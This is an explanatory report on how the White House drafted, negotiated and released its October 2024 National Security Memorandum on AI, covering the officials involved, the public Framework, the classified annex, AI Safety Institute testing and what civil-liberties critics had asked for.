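# How the Biden administration drafted its October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI

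## The order that required the memorandum, and its deadline

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) is a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden issued to US departments and agencies on October 24, 2024. It was the first national security memorandum on AI, according to the accompanying White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024). Biden set three objectives in the official text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024): the United States must lead the world's development of safe, secure and trustworthy AI; the government must use powerful AI for national security, with appropriate safeguards; and the government must keep building a stable and responsible framework for governing AI internationally. The package also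 includes a classified annex and a public companion document (the Framework).

Biden ordered the work a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110, his broad order on AI of October 30, 2023. Subsection 4.8 gave two senior aides 270 days to produce a proposed memorandum. Because the order is public, the assignment is far easier to establish than most of the drafting that followed.

### What a national security memorandum can do

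A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch, and it has the same legal force as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its authoritative legal advice, settled the point in *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000). Randolph Moss, the office's acting head, reasoned that the legal effect of a president's decision depends on its substance, not on the document's title. He cited a 1945 opinion that had treated even a letter from President Roosevelt as a directive with the force of law. NSM-25 therefore bound agencies as much as the order that called for it did.

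Any presidential directive must rest on a power the president already holds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains, and Congress can nullify what the president does with a power it delegated. A memorandum can require the Secretary of Defense to write guidance by a certain date, but it cannot change the statutes the secretary works under or provide the money. Section 8 of NSM-25 includes the usual requirement that agencies carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations." The same section rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so someone harmed by an agency's neglect of NSM-25 could not sue based on the memorandum alone.

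A president also cannot bind a successor. According to Moss, a directive survives a change of administration until a later president acts. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, and in another order (Federal Register, 2025) he told aides to review everything agencies had done under it. NSM-25 stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026.

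### The gap in the civilian rules

The legal category of "national security system" is much of the reason for a separate memorandum. The definition, at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6), covers an information system run by an agency or on its behalf if the system's use involves intelligence activities, cryptologic activities related to national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions, except routine administrative ones such as payroll and personnel management, and any system that agencies protect at all times under the procedures for classified information.

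The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote the AI rules for the rest of the government. Its director, Shalanda Young, set them out in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which officials call M-24-10. The memorandum required each agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and to follow minimum practices wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. It does not cover AI "when it is being used as a component of a ..."

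The exemption applied to individual systems rather than whole departments, so M-24-10 covered an AI tool for payroll on an ordinary Pentagon network but not one built into a weapon. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were also exempt from some other requirements, such as publishing an itemized inventory of their AI uses.

OMB released a draft for public comment on November 1, 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, and commenters criticized the exemption. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarizes their objections and responds to them. Some commenters thought the definition was so broad that an agency could exempt a system with only a trivial national security purpose, and they named law enforcement and immigration as areas where this might happen. Others asked how the exemption would apply to systems that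 serve both national security and other purposes, or that civilian and intelligence agencies share.

OMB left the exemption unchanged, mainly because Biden had already directed in section 10.1(i) of the order that the civilian guidance would not apply to national security systems and that the memorandum under subsection 4.8 would address them. OMB added that agencies could not apply the "national security system" label lightly, since federal law limits the grounds for it and the label brings strict cybersecurity controls. That is a fair answer to the worry about bad faith, but a weaker one for mixed systems, where an agency might apply the definition honestly and still exempt a tool that affects the public from the civilian rules. The American Civil Liberties Union complained on the day of M-24-10's release that exceptions for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut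 the memorandum's protections."

Some policies already covered AI uses outside M-24-10. In a footnote, Young pointed to the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's ethical principles for AI, and Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. But those policies belonged to particular institutions. For 210 days, from March 28, 2024 until the release of NSM-25, the government had no general counterpart to M-24-10 for national security systems. The Framework, reproduced in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, closed that gap by stating that every federal use of AI falls under either M-24-10 and its successors or the Framework itself.

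### What subsection 4.8 asked for

The order appears in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal. Biden put two people in charge: the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (the national security adviser), then Jake Sullivan, and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy, then Bruce Reed. They were to "oversee an interagency process," the meetings and written reviews through which departments agree on a text before it goes to the president, but the order did not name a drafter.

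Biden was more specific about the contents. The memorandum had to address the governance of AI used in national security systems or for military and intelligence purposes, and to take account of efforts already under way. It had to outline actions for the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence community and other relevant agencies, covering both the risks of AI and its benefits. Two further requirements gave it most of its substance:

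- Guidance on the continued adoption of AI for national security, including specific assurance and risk-management practices for uses that may affect the rights or safety of people in the United States category of "United States persons" and, "in appropriate contexts," of others.
- Continued action against the use of AI by adversaries and other foreign actors in ways that threaten the military, the intelligence agencies, or the security of the country and its allies.

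The first of these covers both adoption and restraint in one sentence, and officials could stress either. In February 2024 Conrad Stosz, then OMB's director of AI, stressed restraint when he told a trade publication that the memorandum would direct risk-management practices for AI uses affecting Americans' rights and safety. By release day the administration's stated purpose was to "galvanize federal government adoption of AI," as quoted in *White House AI Memo Promises to Balance National Security Interests with Privacy* (Miller and Lennett, 2024).

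Subsection 4.8 does not require the memorandum's drafters to consult the public or publish the result, so anything they did to hear from outsiders or release their text was their own choice or the president's. Two subsections earlier, Biden did tell the Commerce Department to run a public consultation, on AI models whose weights, the numerical parameters that make a trained model work, are widely available.

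### Submission or signature

The deadline applied to a draft. Biden gave his aides 270 days for "developing and submitting a proposed National Security Memorandum on AI to the President," and section 10.1(i) also called the memorandum "proposed." Subsection 4.8 did not set a date for Biden to sign it or require him to sign it at all. For the civilian rules, by contrast, the order required OMB's director to "issue guidance" within 150 days, and Young did so on day 150.

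| Day | Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Text of the order |
| 150 | March 28, 2024 | OMB issues the civilian rules, M-24-10, on their deadline | Text of M-24-10 |
| 270 | July 26, 2024 | Deadline for submitting the proposed memorandum | Text of the order, counted forward |
| 360 | October 24, 2024 | Biden issues NSM-25 | Official text and fact sheet |
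| 366 | October 30, 2024 | White House declares the order's first-year actions complete | Fact sheet |

The memorandum was therefore released 90 days after the submission deadline. The editors of the official compilation of presidential documents noted that they had no original to check the text against, so even the signing date depends on the published version.

### Was it on time?

The administration repeatedly claimed to have met the order's deadlines. On day 270, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) announced that agencies had completed all of the order's 270-day actions "on schedule." The anniversary fact sheet, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive* (2024), made the same claim about every action due in the first year,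 more than one hundred in all, and listed the memorandum among the results. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, said again in December 2024 that every deliverable had been on time.

The July claim is the relevant one for the memorandum, but oddly, the memorandum is not among the nineteen accomplishments in the fact sheet's numbered lists. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024), which reported the announcement the same day, does not include it among the milestones either. The fact sheet's sentence about punctuality also refers to what "federal agencies" had completed, while subsection 4.8 assigned the memorandum to two White House aides, so the sentence may not cover it.

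One account of the July 26 announcement does list the memorandum. MeriTalk (2024), a trade publication on government technology, reported that the National Security Council had "delivered to the president" the first national security memorandum on AI, in line with the 270-day directive. The article gives no source for that sentence, but it includes details missing from the fact sheet's prose, such as two technology contests at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two departments finishing tasks more than three months early. The fact sheet ended with a table of completed activities, and the reporter most likely took these details and the line about delivery from there. If so, the article repeats the White House's own account and is not independent confirmation of it.

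That account is still plausible. That July, the White House was willing to count a document as finished before making it public. Commerce also had 270 days to submit a report to the president, on models with widely available weights, and the fact sheet credited the department with having "prepared" a report that it would "soon release." A draft memorandum submitted to the president would have met the same standard. According to Axios, Biden's staff were also due to brief him on AI that Friday afternoon and update him on the order. The briefing would have been a natural occasion to hand over a draft, though no source connects the two.

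Researchers at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, applied a stricter test in their public tracker of the order's requirements. They marked a requirement as implemented only if they found sufficient public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet. They last updated the implementation status on June 18, 2024, more than five weeks before the deadline, so they never graded the July claims. The submission would probably have failed their test because it left no public trace of its own.

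The draft was probably finished on time under the order's terms, but this rests on the word of the people responsible for finishing it. The deadline applied only to the draft, so it would be a mistake to count the memorandum as 90 days late because of when it was signed. The claim to have finished "on schedule" can be correct even if the July text was rough and departments went on arguing over it into the fall.

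It is not known whether they did. The public record has no transmittal note, no copy of the proposed text and no statement from a named official about the draft's status between July 26 and October 24. Biden may have had a finished memorandum and waited to sign it, or he may have sent it back for more work. It is also unclear whether the classified annex and the Framework went to him in July or later.

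Axios had pointed out in July that a new Trump administration would find the order much harder to repeal if agencies had already completed most of its tasks. NSM-25 counted many of its deadlines from the day of signature, so the later signing left agencies less time to finish those tasks before Biden's term ended. If he had signed on July 26, the 90-day tasks would have been due on October 24, with almost three months of his term left. Because he signed on October 24, they were due on January 22, 2025, two days after he left office. The 180-day tasks, which included each department's guidance on AI in national security systems, were not due until April.

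## Who ran the drafting and how agencies agreed on the text

Aides as senior as Sullivan and Reed usually have the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) write directives. Congress created the council in 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. The president has the final say, but the staff has become "a major factor" in forming policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). The national security adviser heads the staff, whose directorates cover particular regions and subjects. The Technology directorate handles technology and national security.

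### The usual procedure

Biden set out his system for making national security decisions in National Security Memorandum 2 (NSM-2), which he signed on February 4, 2021. Bellinger (2021), a former legal adviser to the NSC, found the overall structure similar to that of earlier presidents from both parties. The NSC is at the top, followed by the Principals Committee, which consists mostly of department heads, and then the Deputies Committee of second-ranking officials. The interagency policy committees are at the bottom, where less senior officials do much of the daily work.

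Senior directors, who run the NSC staff's directorates, generally chair the interagency policy committees, according to *Global Climate Change Policy (NSC)*, a Council on Foreign Relations teaching case. Committee members collect the departments' views, develop options and work out what resources each option would need. The Deputies Committee decides which of these committees to set up, assigns their work and reviews it before passing it upward.

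By custom, a directive moves through this system in roughly six steps:

1. A directorate of the NSC staff writes a draft and keeps control of the text.
2. The directorate circulates the draft, and departments send back comments and edits.
3. An interagency policy committee works through the disagreements.
4. The Deputies Committee takes up whatever disputes remain, and the Principals Committee any that the deputies cannot settle.
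5. Lawyers check the text against existing law.
6. The national security adviser sends the final version to the president, who decides whether to sign it.

Staff can repeat or reorder these steps, and lawyers often read early drafts. The Congressional Research Service (2017) described the system as "purposefully designed to be flexible" so that each president can adapt it. The usual procedure is therefore only a guide to what probably happened with NSM-25. Congressional hearings add little detail, because the national security adviser and NSC staff do not routinely testify.

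### What officials disclosed about the process

On June 24, 2024, a month before the deadline, NSC staff members Maher Bitar and Tarun Chhabra discussed the unfinished memorandum on stage with Ellen Nakashima of the Washington Post. The transcript, part of the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Strategy Initiative Launch Event* (2024), is the best account from the time of the drafting.

Bitar said the officials running the process called it a small group, but joked that "it's the largest small group you can imagine." In NSC usage, a small group is normally a meeting with restricted attendance. He named the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department with its national laboratories, the State Department, and parts of the Justice Department, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. He also mentioned the US Agency for International Development to show how widely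 the agencies' missions differed.

The White House addressed the finished memorandum, NSM-25, to a long list of officials that included the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce, and Health and Human Services. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, it is more than twice as long as any other Biden national security memorandum except NSM-22, which covers critical infrastructure. Every agency given a task had a reason to argue over its wording, so a document this long probably took a lot of negotiation.

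Bitar's joke is good evidence that a large interagency group worked on the text. He did not say how senior its members were, how often they met or whether the Deputies Committee considered the draft. Neither did the two unnamed officials who briefed reporters on October 23, the day before the release. One of them said only that "we've been engaged in a policy process over the last year or so," according to the White House transcript of the call. The Deputies Committee probably did consider the draft, because it gave orders to so many departments, but this is a guess.

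There is less evidence about the legal review. On the same call, an official said that "parallel to the policy process here, we have a lawyers group" that was working "very intensively" on compliance with existing law and on new legal questions. The group may have been reviewing how agencies used AI, either instead of the draft memorandum or in addition to it. The official was answering a question from Patrick Tucker of Defense One about the error rates of commercial AI tools and the privacy of Americans' data, and the rest of the answer was about accrediting systems, running pilots and keeping the Framework up to date. The official also used the present tense, though the text was already finished.

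Lawyers controlled what officials could say about the draft. When Nakashima asked in June whether the memorandum was about to come out, Bitar answered, "I think our lawyers told us that we can say this summer." Her question had combined the public release and the 270-day deadline, so it is not certain which one he meant. Export Compliance Daily's *New AI Nat'l Security Memo Coming This Summer, US Officials Say* (2024) took him to mean publication. That reading is more likely, since the deadline was already public and lawyers had little reason to restrict what he said about it. If it is right, the NSC staff expected in June to publish by September, and the October 24 release came about a month later than planned. Before the delay, Bitar had called the memorandum "a complex task."

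### Sullivan, Chhabra and Bitar

Biden's order gave Sullivan's office formal responsibility for the memorandum. Sullivan also appears to have given directions along the way. In June, Chhabra said that the NSC staff was pressing agencies to experiment with new AI models so that an adversary would not surprise them, and that this was "the direction from the national security advisor." None of this shows whether Sullivan edited the text or settled particular disputes between departments.

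Chhabra ran the Technology directorate. In June 2024 he was senior director for technology and national security. Later biographies list a higher title, deputy assistant to the president and coordinator for technology and national security, so he apparently rose in rank during the drafting or soon after it. He told Nakashima about "the national security memorandum that we're developing now." She described him and Bitar as both "at the center of this," and neither objected.

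The Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading policy on export controls, investment restrictions and data security, and with coordinating strategy on AI and semiconductors, but does not mention the memorandum. Neither does the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). Both pages are short career summaries, so the omission proves little. Both appeared after he became head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic.

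The evidence is mixed on the common claim that the Technology directorate led the drafting. Chhabra's remarks support it, as does the fact that senior directors normally chair the committees in their own field. But Bitar, who held a more senior post than Chhabra's in June 2024, spoke of "the process that we're running."

Bitar became coordinator for intelligence and defense policy in January 2024, more than two months into the drafting period. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Maher Bitar* describes him as the most senior White House official coordinating policy in those two areas. He had earlier run the NSC's intelligence programs directorate and, before that, was general counsel to the House intelligence committee. The memorandum was chiefly meant to govern the use of AI by the agencies he coordinated.

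On stage, Bitar explained which agencies the memorandum would cover, how it would build on the Pentagon's existing safeguards and why part of it would be secret. Chhabra spoke more about frontier models, cyber operations and China. This looks like a division of labor between a technology office and an office that dealt with the military and the spy agencies, although it was partly due to how Nakashima directed her questions. The Technology directorate was probably in charge of the draft, though neither man said so, and Bitar's part was too large to credit the directorate alone.

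### The chief of staff's office

Biden's order had given the chief of staff's office, through Reed, an equal share of the assignment, and it is the main evidence of Reed's role. Civil society groups also wrote to him about the draft in July 2024, so they evidently regarded him as one of the people in charge, but their letter does not describe what he did.

Buchanan, the AI adviser in the same office, had previously worked in the NSC's Technology directorate as a director for technology and national security. He had also worked with Chhabra on the October 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China. He discussed both at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on December 9, 2024, about six weeks after the release of NSM-25. CSIS published the transcript as *International AI Policy* (2024).

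Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan, told him that an earlier panelist had found NSM-25 very different from the executive order and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding White House paper. The panelist thought the documents read like the work of two different administrations. Buchanan replied that the administration's AI policy "was written by the same people" and that he thought the documents were consistent.

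Buchanan's remark is the most direct public statement about who wrote NSM-25. He was defending the policy's consistency, though, and moments later he credited Alondra Nelson and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy with leading the work on the Blueprint, so he cannot have meant that a single team wrote all three documents. The remark does suggest that the order and the memorandum shared some writers, very likely including Buchanan.

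Buchanan's description of one assignment in NSM-25 supports the same conclusion. The memorandum directs the chief of staff to coordinate efforts, with the Energy Department and others, to speed up permits for data centers and the power plants and transmission lines that serve them. Buchanan called this "the tasking that we gave to ourselves," then added that the president had given it "to us very directly." By "we" he may have meant the whole White House, but an office rarely receives a task like this without agreeing to the wording. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the choice of the chief of staff, rather than the Energy Department alone, as a sign of the issue's political priority.

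The chief of staff's office therefore probably wrote or negotiated at least the passage on infrastructure. Its influence on the rest of the memorandum is unclear. Buchanan discussed the memorandum's reasoning in detail, but a White House adviser on AI would have known the text well even if others had drafted most of it.

None of these officials named the more junior staff who did the writing. Buchanan mentioned one colleague, Chris McGuire, but only in connection with the 2022 chip controls, so the mention is not evidence that McGuire helped write the memorandum.

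### The industry meeting in September 2024

Between the July deadline and the signature, the White House met with the companies that would have to build the infrastructure. Buchanan said that the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser and the director of the National Economic Council (the White House office for economic policy) convened the chief executives of AI companies in September. Chip makers, data center builders and electric utilities also took part. Buchanan described "a very in-depth conversation" about the bottlenecks the companies faced, and said that the government had since moved faster on permits.

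He said the meeting was the first thing the White House did about the memorandum's infrastructure task, "even prior to the NSM, because we knew it was coming." By September, officials were confident enough of the infrastructure passage to start acting on it, so that part of the draft was probably close to final. Other parts may still have been open.

The remark also raises the question of whether the executives influenced the memorandum. Buchanan described the meeting as an early start on carrying out the policy, and he did not say that anyone showed the companies a draft or asked for their views on one. But the officials responsible for the memorandum heard what the executives said about permits and power several weeks before Biden signed it, when they could still change it.

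Companies had certainly been talking to the drafters about protecting AI models from theft. In June, Chhabra described "an ongoing conversation" with the leading AI laboratories on the subject, and said the government and the firms broadly agreed that they needed to do more. Bitar said the NSC staff would build this work into the memorandum. It is impossible to tell from the two men's comments who first proposed what.

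### The release

The White House briefed reporters by video call on October 23. The moderator gave them the names of the two senior officials "for your awareness, not for your reporting," and the published transcript omits the names. The remarks about a year-long process and a lawyers' group are therefore anonymous, although the White House's own transcript is a reliable record of the wording.

Reporters could not publish anything until 6:00 the next morning. The moderator promised them written materials after the call, so they apparently had to ask their questions before reading the memorandum. The four who got a turn asked about autonomous weapons, companies' voluntary safety commitments, unreliable commercial tools, export controls and the limits on agencies' use of AI. Nobody asked who had written the document or what the departments had disagreed about.

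On a call the day before the memorandum's release, one of the officials described it as "signed by the President." The official text is dated October 24, but Biden may already have signed it by the time of the call.

Sullivan announced on October 24 that Biden had signed the memorandum, speaking at the National Defense University in Washington, which trains military officers and civilian officials for senior national security posts. An official had said on the call that the White House chose this audience because its members would have to carry out much of the policy. Sullivan told them they would implement the memorandum "with no time to lose." He also asked Congress to fund its requirements.

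He began by thanking the people who had put "their blood, sweat, toil, and tears" into producing it. He mentioned colleagues in the intelligence community, the Defense Department and the NSC, but named no individuals. He left out the chief of staff's office, as well as the Commerce and Energy departments, which had received some of the largest tasks. He was speaking to soldiers and intelligence officers and had an obvious reason to thank their agencies first, so the list is weak evidence of who did the most work.

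## What was published, what was classified and what critics had asked for

The policy Sullivan announced came in three documents. The public memorandum, NSM-25, sets objectives and assigns agencies specific tasks, usually with deadlines. The public Framework sets rules for using AI in national security systems. The classified annex covers issues the White House considered too sensitive to publish.

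### Why the Framework was separate

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) allowed the Deputies Committee to change it with only a meeting, whereas changing NSM-25 would have taken a new presidential directive. CSIS gives this as one reason for separating the two documents. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan promised regular updates because new capabilities or legal issues might emerge. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist and former Biden White House official, called the arrangement a good tactic in expert reactions collected by Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

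The deputies could remove protections from the Framework as easily as add them, and NSM-25 only partly limited this. Section 4.2(e) required every version of the Framework to include, among other things, prohibited uses, minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, a yearly inventory and whistleblower protections. But the section did not specify which uses to prohibit, so the deputies could have rewritten that entire list.

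NSM-25 is mainly about the most advanced general-purpose models, while the Framework applies to all AI in national security systems, including older and simpler tools.

The Deputies Committee's role in the Framework is better documented than its role in NSM-25. The memorandum required the committee to approve the Framework, and the White House released both documents on October 24, so the deputies had presumably approved it by then. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* also treats the Framework as the committee's document.

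### The classified annex

Only a few public statements mention the classified annex. Bitar said in June 2024 that "there will be a portion that will remain classified." Section 1 of NSM-25 has one sentence about the annex, which states that it addresses "additional sensitive national security issues, including countering adversary use of AI" that endangers the United States. An unnamed official told reporters on October 23 that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex "primarily addresses adversary threats," according to the White House transcript.

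The last statement is a reporting duty in section 6 of the White House text. The heads of the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the US mission to the United Nations and the US Agency for International Development had to report to the president within 270 days, then yearly for at least five years. The reports had to account for the tasks the memorandum gave them, including those in the annex. The annex therefore contains orders to agencies, but the wording does not show which of the seven received them.

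### Frontier models and the Cold War precedent

The memorandum concentrates on frontier AI models, which section 7 defines as general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. Most earlier military AI used supervised learning, in which developers train a system on labeled examples to do one job, such as recognizing vehicles in images. A large language model can do many jobs, and private companies had built the best ones with little government involvement. Section 1 suggests that shared general-purpose systems may replace many of the agencies' purpose-built tools. It also gives four reasons to expect further progress: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, rising investment and larger training sets.

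In his interview at CSIS, Buchanan said defense officials could truthfully say that they had used AI for decades, but that this was no longer enough. The government now had to work out how to bring in systems it had neither invented nor paid for, he said. Sullivan said experts disagreed on whether progress would accelerate or level off, and that he had to prepare the government for both.

Some specialists thought the memorandum focused too narrowly on frontier models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), pointed out that it does not specify any military applications for these models and leaves out the smaller models and onboard computing used in drones. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote in Just Security that many of the most transformative defense uses of AI so far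 had little to do with frontier models. Drexel's colleague Caleb Withers defended the focus on frontier models in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary, arguing that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where current models had disappointed.

Withers wrote about where AI was heading, and Bresnick and Drexel mostly about what had already worked, so both sides may have been right. Still, NSM-25 offered little help to an agency whose best use of AI was small and specialized.

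Unnamed US officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gives NSC-68 as an example, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive buildup of nuclear and conventional arms in response to the Soviet nuclear program. Buchanan was more modest on the record. Asked about such "legendary documents," he said "we will not put ourselves in that category," although he thought the memorandum placed AI on a par with the technologies those documents covered.

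The comparison with NSC-68 helps explain why NSM-25 opens with so much argument, when a list of tasks would have satisfied Biden's order. The comparison is weaker on substance, and CSIS itself called it imperfect because NSM-25 does not call for an arms buildup. NSC-68 also remained secret until 1975, whereas Biden published most of his memorandum immediately, partly because he needed companies and allies to act on it.

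### A charter for the AI Safety Institute

An official on the October 23 call described NSM-25 as "a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute." The institute (AISI) was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Section 3.3 made it the government's main contact for companies that volunteer their frontier models for safety testing, before or after release. AISI would lead the unclassified tests, the Energy Department would handle nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would run classified tests of cyber risks. Each agency still decided whether a model was fit for its own national security work, and AISI had no part in that decision.

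One tasking shows how this was supposed to work. Within 180 days, by April 22, 2025, AISI had to "pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before their public release. The tests had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behavior autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with these capabilities;
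- pose other risks that AISI identified.

AISI then had to share its findings, and any fixes to make before release, with the national security adviser, the developer and other agencies as appropriate. AISI only had to "pursue" testing, "subject to private sector cooperation," so it could have complied even if every company had refused.

Buchanan defended the voluntary approach, saying that the institute could not bind anyone and that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to early testing because the government's expertise impressed them. Employees at AI companies had told him, for example, that they knew little about how AI might affect biological risks and were glad of help from government specialists. Such help is a good reason for companies to take part, but it does not address those that refuse.

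ITI, a trade association for technology companies, praised AISI's prominent role, according to *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024). In *Implications of Biden's national security memorandum for artificial intelligence*, R Street, a think tank that favors limited government, was warier of giving AISI, a Commerce Department body, a larger role in national security. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET counted eight deliverables due from AISI within a year and objected that they fell on an institute that "lacks significant funding and staff."

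### What the July letter asked for

Twelve civil society organizations signed the July 2024 letter to Sullivan and Reed, as did three policy experts acting as individuals. The organizations included the Brennan Center for Justice (a legal policy institute), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund. The signatories wanted M-24-10, the civilian rules, to be the baseline for national security systems too.

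The signers came closest to success on alignment with M-24-10, the rules for civilian agencies. NSM-25 required the Framework to be as consistent as possible with those rules, and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center wrote in Just Security that the safeguards for high-impact uses broadly resembled them. Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to weigh its benefits and risks, check the quality of its data, test it in realistic conditions and look for harmful bias. The agency was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks.

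One large gap was notice and redress for people harmed by national security systems. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected that they had no assurance of either, unlike people affected by civilian systems. The Framework provides for notice and appeals, with qualifications, but only for federal employees, service members and people with job offers. For everyone else, it only suggests that oversight officials make sure their agencies can handle complaints.

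**Public disclosure.** The letter asked for a process to disclose which systems the memorandum covered, how agencies used AI in them and what safeguards applied. The White House agreed to much less. Departments had to publish their guidance where feasible and list any prohibited or high-impact categories they added, but both could have classified annexes. Agencies had to compile a yearly inventory of their high-impact uses for the national security adviser, but did not have to publish even a summary. Patel pointed out that outsiders could not tell whether a given program came under the Framework or M-24-10, and therefore which safeguards it was supposed to have.

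**Outside oversight.** The signers warned against letting the national security agencies "grade [their] own homework" and asked for regular reports to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Neither NSM-25 nor the Framework mentions the board or creates a new report to Congress. The Framework does call for an independent evaluation of each high-impact system "to the extent practicable," but the evaluator can be the agency's own chief AI officer.

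The critics slightly overstated the gap. The Framework requires civil liberties and privacy officers to include every waiver of the safeguards in their annual reports under Public Law 110-53, passed in 2007. That law already requires such officers at the main security agencies to report to congressional committees and the board, so some information could reach outsiders. But Patel warned that these reports had often been "sanitized" and short on detail.

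In their letter, critics had asked that waivers of safeguards be strictly necessary and limited in time. Under the Framework, only an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard, in writing and for one system at a time. The officer had to conclude that following the safeguard would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations," or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer then had to inform agency leaders immediately, and the department head and national security adviser within three days. Departments had to publish the number of waivers each year.

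These are real limits, and a waiver could not lift an outright prohibition. But a waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed any number of times, and "unacceptable impediment" is a loose test. The chief AI officer, who decided on waivers, was also responsible for promoting AI within the agency and removing barriers to its use, and so had a reason to grant them.

**Banned uses.** The signers listed uses they wanted the government to ban or heavily restrict. The Framework prohibited nine uses and let agencies continue a longer list of high-impact uses if they followed the safeguards.

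| Use named in the letter | Treatment in the Framework |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance, including biometric surveillance | No general ban; real-time tracking or identification based solely on biometrics, for military or police action, is high-impact |
| Choosing targets for attack | No ban; AI estimates of civilian casualties require rigorous testing and trained oversight, and existing Pentagon policy covers autonomous weapons |
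| Emotion recognition | Banned, except for "a lawful and justified reason" |
| Profiling and risk scoring | Banned if it unlawfully disadvantages people by race, religion or similar traits; labeling someone a security threat is high-impact |
| Tracking protected speech and activity | Banned if based "solely" on the exercise of legal rights |
| Predictive policing | Not among the prohibitions |
| Social media monitoring | No ban; high-impact if it takes place in the United States, affects US persons or bears on immigration |
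| Immigration enforcement | AI may not make the final decision on a person's status or entry; influencing one significantly is high-impact |

Several of the prohibitions, such as the ban on using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech, added little to existing law. Others were more substantial, barring agencies from using biometric data alone to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and from removing human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense (2024), a trade publication, concluded that the documents regulated sensitive uses rather than banning them, which fairly describes most of the list.

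Patel and Toomey singled out the word "solely." They argued that an agency that wanted to monitor a protester could usually point to another reason, and Toomey said the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security had long got around similar rules this way. DFRLab's *National Security Memorandum (NSM) on Artificial Intelligence*, an Atlantic Council review, also found some of the bans narrowly drafted, but Patel and Toomey contributed to it, so it is not independent confirmation.

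It is not known whether the letter changed anything. No earlier draft is public, and no official has credited the signers with a particular provision. For example, the White House may have planned the ban on emotion recognition before July.

### The critics and the officials' reply

After the release, critics mainly complained about who would enforce the rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) found that oversight was mostly inside the agencies and that the public reporting requirements lacked detail. EPIC, the ACLU and the Brennan Center had signed the July letter, so their disappointment is not surprising. Two former White House national security officials had similar concerns, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss as advocacy.

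Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the NSC, credited the administration with taking the risks to democratic values seriously. But she noted that NSM-25 required reports to the president and the national security adviser and none to Congress. She thought secrecy made outside scrutiny more important because the public could not check the agencies' decisions. She also wanted an interagency group led by the NSC to review high-impact operations, rather than leaving each agency to judge its own. Brianna Rosen, who had worked on the NSC staff, saw the same problem with waivers. Both discussed the Framework as if it were still to come, so they were apparently judging the memorandum alone. The published Framework did not add the outside review they wanted.

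The classified annex made the problem worse, since nobody outside the government could compare the orders in it with the public safeguards. R Street also noted that the public could not see the full memorandum, but unlike the civil liberties groups, it worried mainly that the limits might hold back useful national security work while adversaries ignored such limits.

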